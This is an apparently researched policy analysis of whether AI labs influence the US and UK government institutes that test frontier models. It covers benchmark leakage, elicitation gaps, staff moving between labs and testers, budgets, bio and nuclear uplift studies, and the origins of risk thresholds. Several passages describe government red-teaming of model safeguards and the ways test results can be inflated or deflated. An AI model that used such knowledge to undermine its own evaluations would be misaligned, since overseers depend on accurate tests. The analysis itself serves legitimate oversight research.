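The training data matters because it may already contain the test. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US institute, described the problem in the Lawfare podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Once the answers to a test leak, developers may train new models on them. A model can then get every question right and still do badly on a slightly different set of questions.

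If a model has memorized 40 leaked questions on a 200-question test and can answer half of the other 160, it scores 120, or 60 percent, although its success rate on unfamiliar questions is 50 percent. Government testers usually can't search the training data for leaked questions, as the developer can, but they can write new questions and keep them secret.

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. Suppose testers get a 40 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, while the lab's own engineers get 65 percent with software they built for that model. Unless the lab shares its result, the testers may conclude that the model falls short of a 50 percent threshold.

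A lab that wants to release its model has more reason to tell government testers that leaked questions inflated the model's score on a dangerous capability than to tell them that its own engineers got a higher score. No published evidence shows that a leading lab has reported errors selectively in a government test, but an outsider would be unlikely to find any while exchanges between labs and testers stay private.

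Officials also rely on companies after a test. UK AISI reports problems to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Unless the institute gets the repaired model and time to attack it again, it has to trust the company's account of the fix. Knight also pointed out that safety depends on who uses a system and for what. Testing the underlying model cannot show who will use it or for what, and the developer holds most of the records of actual use.

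Government testers also have knowledge that the companies lack and need. An office that examines models from several competitors can notice when one company's results look out of line, while each company sees the inside of only its own models. Officials can consult weapons specialists and classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and CAISI's agreements allow for this.

### People who have worked on both sides

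Few people know how to test a frontier model thoroughly, and many of them learned at the labs. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and joined the US institute in 2024. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. UK AISI advertises its senior alumni from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have included Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who worked at both, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

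People have also moved from government testing to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, six months after announcing testing agreements with two companies, and later took a job at one of them, Anthropic. By June 2025 Knight was leading work on safety and evaluations at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

Government testers also recruit from outside the labs. Davies, the British specialist in breaking safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. In September 2025, UK AISI appointed an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, Transformer reported. Chris Fall, who ran CAISI for part of 2026, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science.

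Hiring from labs could produce the cultural capture that Kwak described. But an evaluator who spent years at OpenAI will also know where a lab's tests tend to fail and which reassurances to distrust.

The prospect of a lab job is probably the greater worry, because it gives serving officials a reason to avoid offending a future employer. But there is no evidence that any of these career moves involved a favor, and UK AISI's record is mild evidence against favoritism. It employs former lab researchers in senior posts and still found the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed when they released their recent models.

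### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Fall within days. News reports differ on whether Burns had started the job, who removed him and why.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the Commerce Department's version on 23 April. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note at the end of the article, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which implied he already worked there.

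The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign, and that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats this account and counts Burns as a director who resigned. Transformer also reports that the White House removed him, four days into his tenure. The Associated Press wrote in a report for ABC News that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days".

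The disagreement over whether he had started may be mostly about wording, since a new official can spend the first four days on paperwork. The disagreement over motive matters more. The department gave no real reason, while the Post's explanation fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The Post's version is therefore more likely, though outsiders cannot check its reporting either.

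If this account is right, the government removed Burns because of his link to a lab, so the episode is a poor example of a lab placing its own man at the head of the agency that tests it. Christiano stayed on, so the government was not applying a general rule against lab alumni. A rule against hiring from one disfavored company would protect CAISI from that company's influence and might help the company's rivals, although nothing suggests that a rival asked for such a rule.

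Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. By that account, Cairncross was already helping to run the American testing center when his office asked the labs to keep new models from the British one.

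Britain is also moving its testers closer to the head of government. In remarks published by Computer Weekly, a minister in Andy Burnham's government confirmed that UK AISI is to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Political leaders in both countries may soon have more day-to-day influence over the testers than any lab does.

### Budgets and headcounts

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million because they count different things. The lowest, $10 million, is the amount Congress set aside for the center. House members cited it when they asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (ARI, 2026). NIST's budget office puts current spending slightly higher, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Transformer's figure is the highest because it includes half of a $10 million federal technology loan that CAISI is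 spreading over two years.

| Body | Annual amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Money set aside by Congress | ARI |
| CAISI | $11.0 million | NIST's figure, June 2026 | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI | About $15 million | Congress's money plus half of the loan | Transformer |
| CAISI | $28.0 million | Request for fiscal year 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | Implied by two press comparisons | ABC News, Transformer |

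The British figure is an inference. The Associated Press's ratio of about eight to one implies $80 million. Transformer started from $15 million and put UK AISI's figure at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The two estimates are close despite the different ratios because the ratios use different baselines.

DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI in July 2026. If Transformer is right that UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, CAISI may have only about 30 people. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of employee. Thirty people would have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess Chinese models and deal with five leading labs that sometimes release new models in the same week.

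CAISI's money comes from Congress and a federal loan, so the companies do not pay for their own tests. CAISI's limited budget still helps or hurts them, because a poorly funded office has fewer people to build its own software for eliciting a model's abilities and is more likely to borrow the developer's. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it in this area.

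OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This counts against the view that the labs want their tester to be weak, although a company might also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator that could force it to cooperate.

The administration's request would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST as a whole by about 28 percent, excluding projects that Congress added. The stated purposes include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. An office that both tests and promotes American AI might judge American models less strictly, even if no company asked it to.

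### Whether testers could manage without the labs

The usual reply to critics is that nobody could test these models properly without the developers' help. Knight made part of this case in 2025, arguing that independent researchers often lack the computing power for thorough safety work and that the government has to coordinate with companies because they now invent most of the technology. She had left the government for an AI company by then, but the merits of her argument don't depend on her employer.

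The case for relying on the companies is largely correct. Officials need early access to find dangerous abilities before a model is released. Without staff who have worked on frontier models, they would probably miss some of what a model can do and judge it safer than it is. A ban on hiring from the labs could therefore help the companies it was meant to restrain.

The reply does not show that access has to be voluntary. In June 2026, Amodei himself proposed "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. One of the ten or so government AI safety institutes that Knight described, the European Union's AI Office, was already a regulator. A law could require labs to take part in the same exchange of models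 and expertise.

Forcing companies to cooperate would help less with information than with access. Officials can demand a copy of a model because they know it exists, but they can't demand the results of an internal experiment in which the model did better than in the government's tests unless they know to ask for them.

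## How companies take part in designing weapons-related tests

A weapons-related test has five stages: choosing a threat scenario, writing the tasks, eliciting the model's ability, deciding which people to compare it with, and scoring the results. A company that influenced any of these stages could change the outcome. The company would usually prefer a low score, so technical help that raises its model's score works against its short-term interest.

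Four projects from 2024 to 2026 have enough public documentation to show who did what. Officials or independent researchers made most of the design decisions, while the companies supplied models and technical advice. Anthropic had a larger role in one project, a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, because it generated the prompts used to test its own product. None of the published accounts describes a company making a test easier to pass, but the people who did the work wrote those accounts and might have left out concessions to the companies.

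### The four projects

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that each institute ran its own tests of Claude and that they worked together on methods. According to NIST, staff from both institutes did the testing and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. The institutes' second report (2024) describes the same arrangement with OpenAI.

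The nuclear project began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, started probing Claude for dangerous information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier with the agency and the national laboratories. The classifier sorts conversations, much as a spam filter sorts email, to identify users who may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. The two sides had to design a test to find out whether this safeguard worked.

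OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their biology project in July 2024. OpenAI's researchers had already found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information relevant to biological threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). The new project was meant to test whether a chatbot could also help people with physical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting pilot study, which had ten participants.

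Active Site, an organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest of the four, a randomized trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was not a government test, but US AISI had written in both of its 2024 reports that laboratory studies of this kind could show real-world risk better than multiple-choice questions.

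| Project | What companies contributed | What officials or independent researchers contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Early access to the models | Choice of tests, prompts, software tools, scoring |
| Nuclear classifier | The model, the classifier, the test prompts | A year of probing, a list of warning signs, example prompts, a check on the results |
| Los Alamos pilot | Access to models, technical advice | Task, participants, scoring, money |
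| Trial with 153 novices | Models, advice on design, a grant from their industry body | Design, recruitment, laboratory work, blinded scoring |

### Choosing the threat scenario

Testers first decide which people they are worried about and what those people would try to do. The AI Security Institute wants to base its tests on specific paths to harm. Working out those paths often requires highly sensitive information about weapons and the people who seek them. Governments hold much of that information, so companies probably have less influence at this stage than at later ones.

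The nuclear project is the clearest example. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff tested Claude in a top secret environment. After a year, they gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic could choose whether to take part and how to use the list, but it could not check the list against the classified information behind it.

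The published biology scenarios are further from weapons. US AISI tested whether Claude and o1 could help with practical research tasks, but did not test knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model, so it may have tested something closer to an attack. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had in mind someone working more or less alone, and they recruited people with no laboratory experience, although the plan the laboratory announced in 2024 had included experts.

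Testing experts or beginners can change the result, because the same model may help one group more than the other. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, while a beginner may not know enough to do either. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore press for a test limited to beginners.

A company could also ask testers to leave out one way of causing harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that a test can support a claim of safety only if evaluators have found every route that a malicious person could find. They doubt that evaluators can justify assuming this for many tests today, and think it may be especially hard to justify when the attacker has a state's resources. Companies can help by sharing their records of what users have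 tried.

### Writing the tasks

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that call for similar skills. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure at the substitute task is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the substitute. If an attacker could buy a finished ingredient, for example, a model's failure to explain how to make it would be little evidence of safety.

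At Los Alamos, participants had to engineer common bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers concluded that such a task should be safe, hard enough that almost nobody can do it without AI, typical of what the imagined attacker would do, divided into parts that people can attempt separately, and measurable with little judgment by an observer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) credits the laboratory with the experimental design and OpenAI with the models and insights into how they work.

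For the joint tests, US AISI took its biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research. It used five of the eight categories, or 1,166 questions, on topics such as reading DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. Neither report says that a company helped make that choice. Public questions save time and let others repeat the test, but their answers can end up in training data. UK AISI wrote many of its cyber tasks itself, partly to avoid this problem. Of the 47 it used on Claude, 32 were private.

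Anthropic had far more control over the tasks in the nuclear project. It used examples from the NNSA to generate several hundred artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and ran its classifier on them. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted its approach in response to the agency's comments, and they repeated the process. The company needed artificial conversations because it had to protect its users' privacy and the agency had to protect its secrets.

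The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. If the total were exactly 300, about 220 would be harmful, including about 11 that the classifier missed, and only about 80 would be harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in a set of 80.

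That is a small sample for a tool that will mostly process harmless conversations. In use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, which a later stage of review cleared. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained and tested the classifier on separate conversations. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial conversations for both training and testing, but Anthropic describes them only as a way to check the classifier. If the company trained the classifier on the same conversations, or kept adjusting it until it did well on them, the published score is too high. The NNSA's review would catch mislabeled conversations, but it would not correct the inflated score.

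### Two benchmarks that many testers share

A benchmark written by outsiders can limit a company's control over its own tests. A research team led by Jon Laurent published LAB-Bench in July 2024, and US AISI was using it within months. In April 2025, a team led by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 279 questions cover how to carry out and troubleshoot virology experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material.

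Hong and colleagues used scores on both benchmarks to choose models for their trial. They do not say who paid for the virology test. Götting also sat on the trial's three-member adjudication committee, which decided who had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis. The committee did not know which participants had used AI, so he had little opportunity to favor either result.

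Developers use the virology test too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a new AI model, among the best performers on the 107 questions that do not require images. Experts answered 21.1 percent of those correctly. The report warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test, since the other 172 questions require images. Using fewer questions also makes a score less precise. A company can therefore influence the result of a test it did not write by choosing which part to run, though in this case the company disclosed its choice.

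Benchmarks lose value as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a question's usefulness as the product of two numbers. The first is high when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and falls as they outgrow it. The second falls as the answer leaks or developers prepare for the question. If both start at 1 and leaks halve the second, the question's usefulness falls to 0.5. If models then improve until the first is 0.2, its usefulness falls to 0.1. Old questions can therefore make all the leading models look alike, even when one has become much more capable.

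Replacing those questions takes scarce experts, and Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark makers will spend too little on this work. A maker that can capture only a fifth of a better test's public value will not make improvements that cost more than a fifth of what they are worth to the public. They also argue that whoever controls a benchmark gains power over how people understand AI progress. Their case is mostly theoretical and does not show that a lab has used this power to weaken a weapons test. It also draws on data from micro1, a platform for expert evaluation work that might benefit if governments accepted the argument.

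### Eliciting the model's ability

Companies can do the most here to make a test more accurate. The testers of o1 received an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. A company's engineers might spot such a fault quickly, and fixing it would make the model look more dangerous, as in the hypothetical case of the cut-off answers.

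The institutes also tuned their software to Claude more than to the models they compared it with. This made them less likely to underestimate the model about to be released, though it would be unfair in an ordinary product comparison. The institutes acknowledged that the uneven tuning could create arbitrary differences between models, especially when scores were close. The joint reports do not mention what advice, if any, the companies gave on prompts or tools.

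Small choices by testers had large effects on results. Giving Claude a programming tool with biology software significantly improved its performance on questions about DNA and protein sequences but made no clear difference on cloning questions. On the cloning questions, o1 matched human experts only when testers gave it 20 tries and took its most common answer. US AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because it would have cost too much, which shows that a tight budget can limit how well testers draw out a model's abilities.

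At Los Alamos, volunteers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use voice and video. They found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press red buttons that did not exist on their equipment. The researchers got better results when they switched to o1 in "deep research" mode, although its long answers slowed people down. OpenAI provided access to both versions and technical help. The switch did not make the test easier for OpenAI to pass, because the better model made uplift easier to detect.

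Hong and colleagues let the AI group use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which kept the classifiers from blocking some of the help the trial was meant to measure. Switching them off presumably required the companies' cooperation.

The participants were less thorough than professional testers. They had four hours of general training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. That may be realistic for novices, but Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. The models they used are also now more than a year old.

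### Setting the human comparison

Interpreting a model's score requires a human comparison. The AI Security Institute lists several decisions that affect this comparison, including how skilled the participants are, how much time they get, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. If a test compares a model directly with experts, stronger experts make the model look less dangerous. In an uplift study, the model looks less dangerous when the participants without AI do well.

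LAB-Bench recruited the doctoral-level experts whose results US AISI used for the joint tests. Those experts had software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models similar tools. Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences and about as well on tables, but worse in the other three categories. The early version of o1 matched them only on tables. Anthropic and OpenAI had no apparent part in choosing the experts, which makes the comparison harder to attribute to either company.

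Los Alamos compared five employees who had the internet and o1 with five who had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it finished all three days of work. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers helped people who got stuck, and the internet-only group did fairly well over two attempts. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

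The trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem. Participants attended four-hour sessions for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked on five tasks that modeled steps in producing a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. The main outcome was how many completed the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent).

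The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. So few people succeeded in either group that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

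This result suits AI companies, which were closely involved in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, helped pay for it, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design and authorized publication, included one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and report that the funders had no authority over design or implementation.

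The companies probably did not arrange the weak result. The researchers registered their main question before participants started and analyzed the data without knowing who had used AI. Independent forecasters predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, far higher than the trial found. The difficulty of the tasks seems to have been an honest mistake, which the researchers discuss openly. Still, the board's role in publication gave an industry representative a say in whether the public would see the result. A future trial with a worse result for the companies would be a harder test of that arrangement.

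### Scoring the results

The last stage turns answers or laboratory work into a score. The scoring rules can determine which side of a danger threshold a model falls on, although where to set that threshold is a separate question.

LAB-Bench lets people decline to answer. US AISI made the models answer every question, then gave the human experts the average score for guessing on each question they had skipped. Suppose an expert gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and skips 20, and each question has four possible answers. The expert would get 5 points for the skipped questions, raising the score from 70 to 75. Without this adjustment, a model that guessed would have an unfair advantage over the experts and might look more dangerous than it was.

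US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply their own answers. The scores of o1 and most of the other models fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had been helping them. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the correct length was 379. Strict marking counts such an answer as completely wrong, though a laboratory worker might find it useful. A company could argue that strict marking is more rigorous while also benefiting from the lower score.

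The Los Alamos data show how much the definition of success can matter in a small study. Three people in the AI group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. Over two attempts, the count was four to three. If success also required laboratory confirmation that the bacteria had produced proinsulin, it was three to two. The researchers published each person's results, so readers can make all three comparisons.

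After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the scoring target for the amount participants had to produce in one task to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little material to reach the original target. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new target to favor a particular result. Their choice of which participants to count also mattered. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

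### What companies cannot see and what officials have found

The strongest evidence against company control comes from tests that use classified information. The NNSA could ask Claude questions that Anthropic's staff had no clearance to read, so the company could not train its model on them. For the cyber tests of o1, government experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, read records of the model's attempts and assessed how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

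Secrecy also keeps out independent scientists, so few people outside the agency could tell if the NNSA set a poor test or accepted a weak one. A company still controls the copy of the model it sends and can explain a bad result to officials in private.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both government institutes found several weaknesses in the company's safeguards, including one that led it to redesign part of the system. But this is Anthropic's own account, and a company has less reason to publicize a weakness it could not fix.

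Anthropic gave those testers versions of its models with no protection, partial protection and full protection, along with internal documents, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. The two sides spoke daily at critical points. This access made the attacks more effective, but it also meant that the testers worked with Anthropic's rules about which requests to prohibit and how to evaluate the answers. They could show that a safeguard failed to enforce those rules, but to notice that a rule was too lenient, they would have needed their own view of what the rules should be.

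### Better tests and easier tests

A change makes a test more accurate if it brings the score closer to what a real attacker could do with the model, whether the score rises or falls. A change that lowers the score without a good reason just makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a company tells an agency that a test's questions have leaked, and the agency drops the test. This may lower the company's score and still make the testing more accurate.

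Most of the help companies gave in these projects either raised scores or would have raised them if it had any effect. Testers can find more ability when a company gives them a model without safeguards, technical advice or a better version of the model. This pattern fits ordinary technical cooperation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use every contact with testers to weaken tests. However, a company might also help generously with a test it expects to pass.

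The remaining doubts are about choices that are easy to defend on technical grounds. A narrower scenario takes fewer resources to test, a harder substitute task may look more realistic, and strict marking can look more scientific. But each choice can also cause testers to miss a dangerous ability, and the published accounts rarely record which alternatives the testers considered or who argued against them.

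Of the companies involved in these tests, Anthropic had the most room to make its own test easier, in the case of the nuclear classifier. It built the classifier and generated the test prompts, so the prompts might have resembled conversations it had already trained the classifier to recognize. No published evidence shows that this happened, and the NNSA had the knowledge and motive to object. The agency could have checked by testing the finished classifier on conversations Anthropic had never seen, but Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

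## Where the risk thresholds came from and how they entered laws and codes

The critics' second premise covers risk thresholds as well as tests. One way to check it is to trace a single threshold, the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, through successive documents. The leading labs wrote the first detailed versions of this threshold, but the concern behind it did not start with them. Governments have copied little of the labs' wording. Mostly they have required each company to write and follow its own threshold, which leaves the labs with more control than they would have if governments had copied their wording.

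### The companies' definitions

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) placed a model at level 3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with search engines and textbooks. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the safety requirements for a level.

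That definition did not specify how skilled the attacker would be or how large an increase counted as substantial. Anthropic acknowledged disagreement about "what increase in risk is meaningful". The definition did exclude other companies' language models from the comparison, so Anthropic's model would still count as dangerous even if a rival's chatbot already gave the same dangerous help.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, had four levels of risk and was more specific about whom a model might help. A model reached "medium" if it helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It reached "high" if it gave meaningful help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and "critical" if it could help anyone at all. OpenAI called these levels speculative.

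The 15 April revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added the word "novice" to the definition of the high threshold. A model now reached that threshold if it gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the term excludes people without that background.

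Anthropic had also begun to describe the attacker. Version 2.2 of its policy concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A degree involves much more training than an introductory course, so a model that could help graduates but not first-year students would cross Anthropic's threshold and might not have crossed OpenAI's original one.

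By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which used capability thresholds. Microsoft's framework referred to a "medium-skilled actor" with a STEM education, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, specified someone with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind described attackers by their resources instead of their education. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, a harder test to meet because a model that only makes an attack easier might not count.

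The companies borrowed from one another. In its 2025 footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic for one procedure and Meta for some of the criteria it used to choose which risks to track. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, uses Anthropic's phrase about basic technical backgrounds as its example of a dangerous capability.

### Earlier sources of the idea

The structure of these frameworks came from outside the labs. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach when it announced its own policy, which lists Paul Christiano, now CAISI's head of AI safety, as one of its developers. Any resemblance between CAISI's thinking about thresholds and the labs' frameworks may be partly because Christiano helped shape both.

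METR also wrote a template, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. It covers models that could help people without the relevant expertise acquire a chemical or biological weapon, or help experts develop an especially severe one. A company that adopted the template would therefore have much the same threshold as OpenAI or Anthropic without copying either.

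The concern about novices is older than any of these documents. Biosecurity scholars had argued for years about "de-skilling", the possibility that new tools would let people with little training do work that once required experts. In 2011, the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker discussed it in relation to synthetic biology. In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens.

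The US government also used similar language before OpenAI published its first thresholds. In July 2023 the White House published voluntary commitments by seven companies, which agreed to test whether their systems could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. On 30 October 2023, about seven weeks before OpenAI's thresholds, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which covered models that could help by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

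This weakens the claim that governments got the idea from company frameworks, but it does not rule out earlier influence by the same companies. The White House negotiated the July commitments with the labs. Four days after the commitments were published, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI could soon enable more people to carry out a large biological attack. Anthropic wrote that its policy followed the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Officials, scholars and companies were reading one another's work and talking to one another in 2023, and the public record does not show who persuaded whom.

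### What governments copied and what they changed

The labs wanted governments to pay attention to their frameworks. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, said the company would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The October revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described good risk governance as "exportable". These statements show an intention to influence policy, one of Carpenter and Moss's requirements for capture. But Anthropic made them openly, and they are what one would expect from a company that sincerely thought its policy made AI safer.

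At the Seoul summit in May 2024, only eight months after Anthropic published its first policy, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. The commitments called for thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Companies would set these thresholds with advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The governments at Seoul adopted the structure of the frameworks but not any lab's definition of a dangerous biological capability.

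NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. The guidance took its definition of a dual-use model, including the phrase about non-experts, from the executive order rather than from a lab. It was voluntary and let developers decide how much risk of misuse to accept. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes the danger as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is closer to the White House's 2023 language than to either lab's threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. This describes the quality of the help but not who receives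 it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined a critical harm partly by the "creation or use" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

| Date | Document | Key wording | Relation to earlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | "lower barriers to entry" | Negotiated with seven companies |
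| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | "substantially increase the risk" | Adds safety levels; no skill level |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | "barrier of entry for non-experts" | Alters the July wording; adds non-experts |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Adds a level of training |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "deemed intolerable" | Copies the framework structure only |
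| July 2024 | AI 800-1, first draft | The executive order's definition | Copied from the order |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | "novice" actors | Alters its own wording; adds the 2021 baseline |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as first passed | "creation or use" of a weapon | Defined by harm, not by the user's skill |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Close to the 2023 White House wording |
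| September 2025 | SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" | New wording |

Lawmakers departed furthest from the labs on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and OpenAI's 2025 framework used similar figures. SB 53 applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The first version of RAISE set the number of people at 100. A biological attack that killed 200 people would meet both states' definitions but not the labs'.

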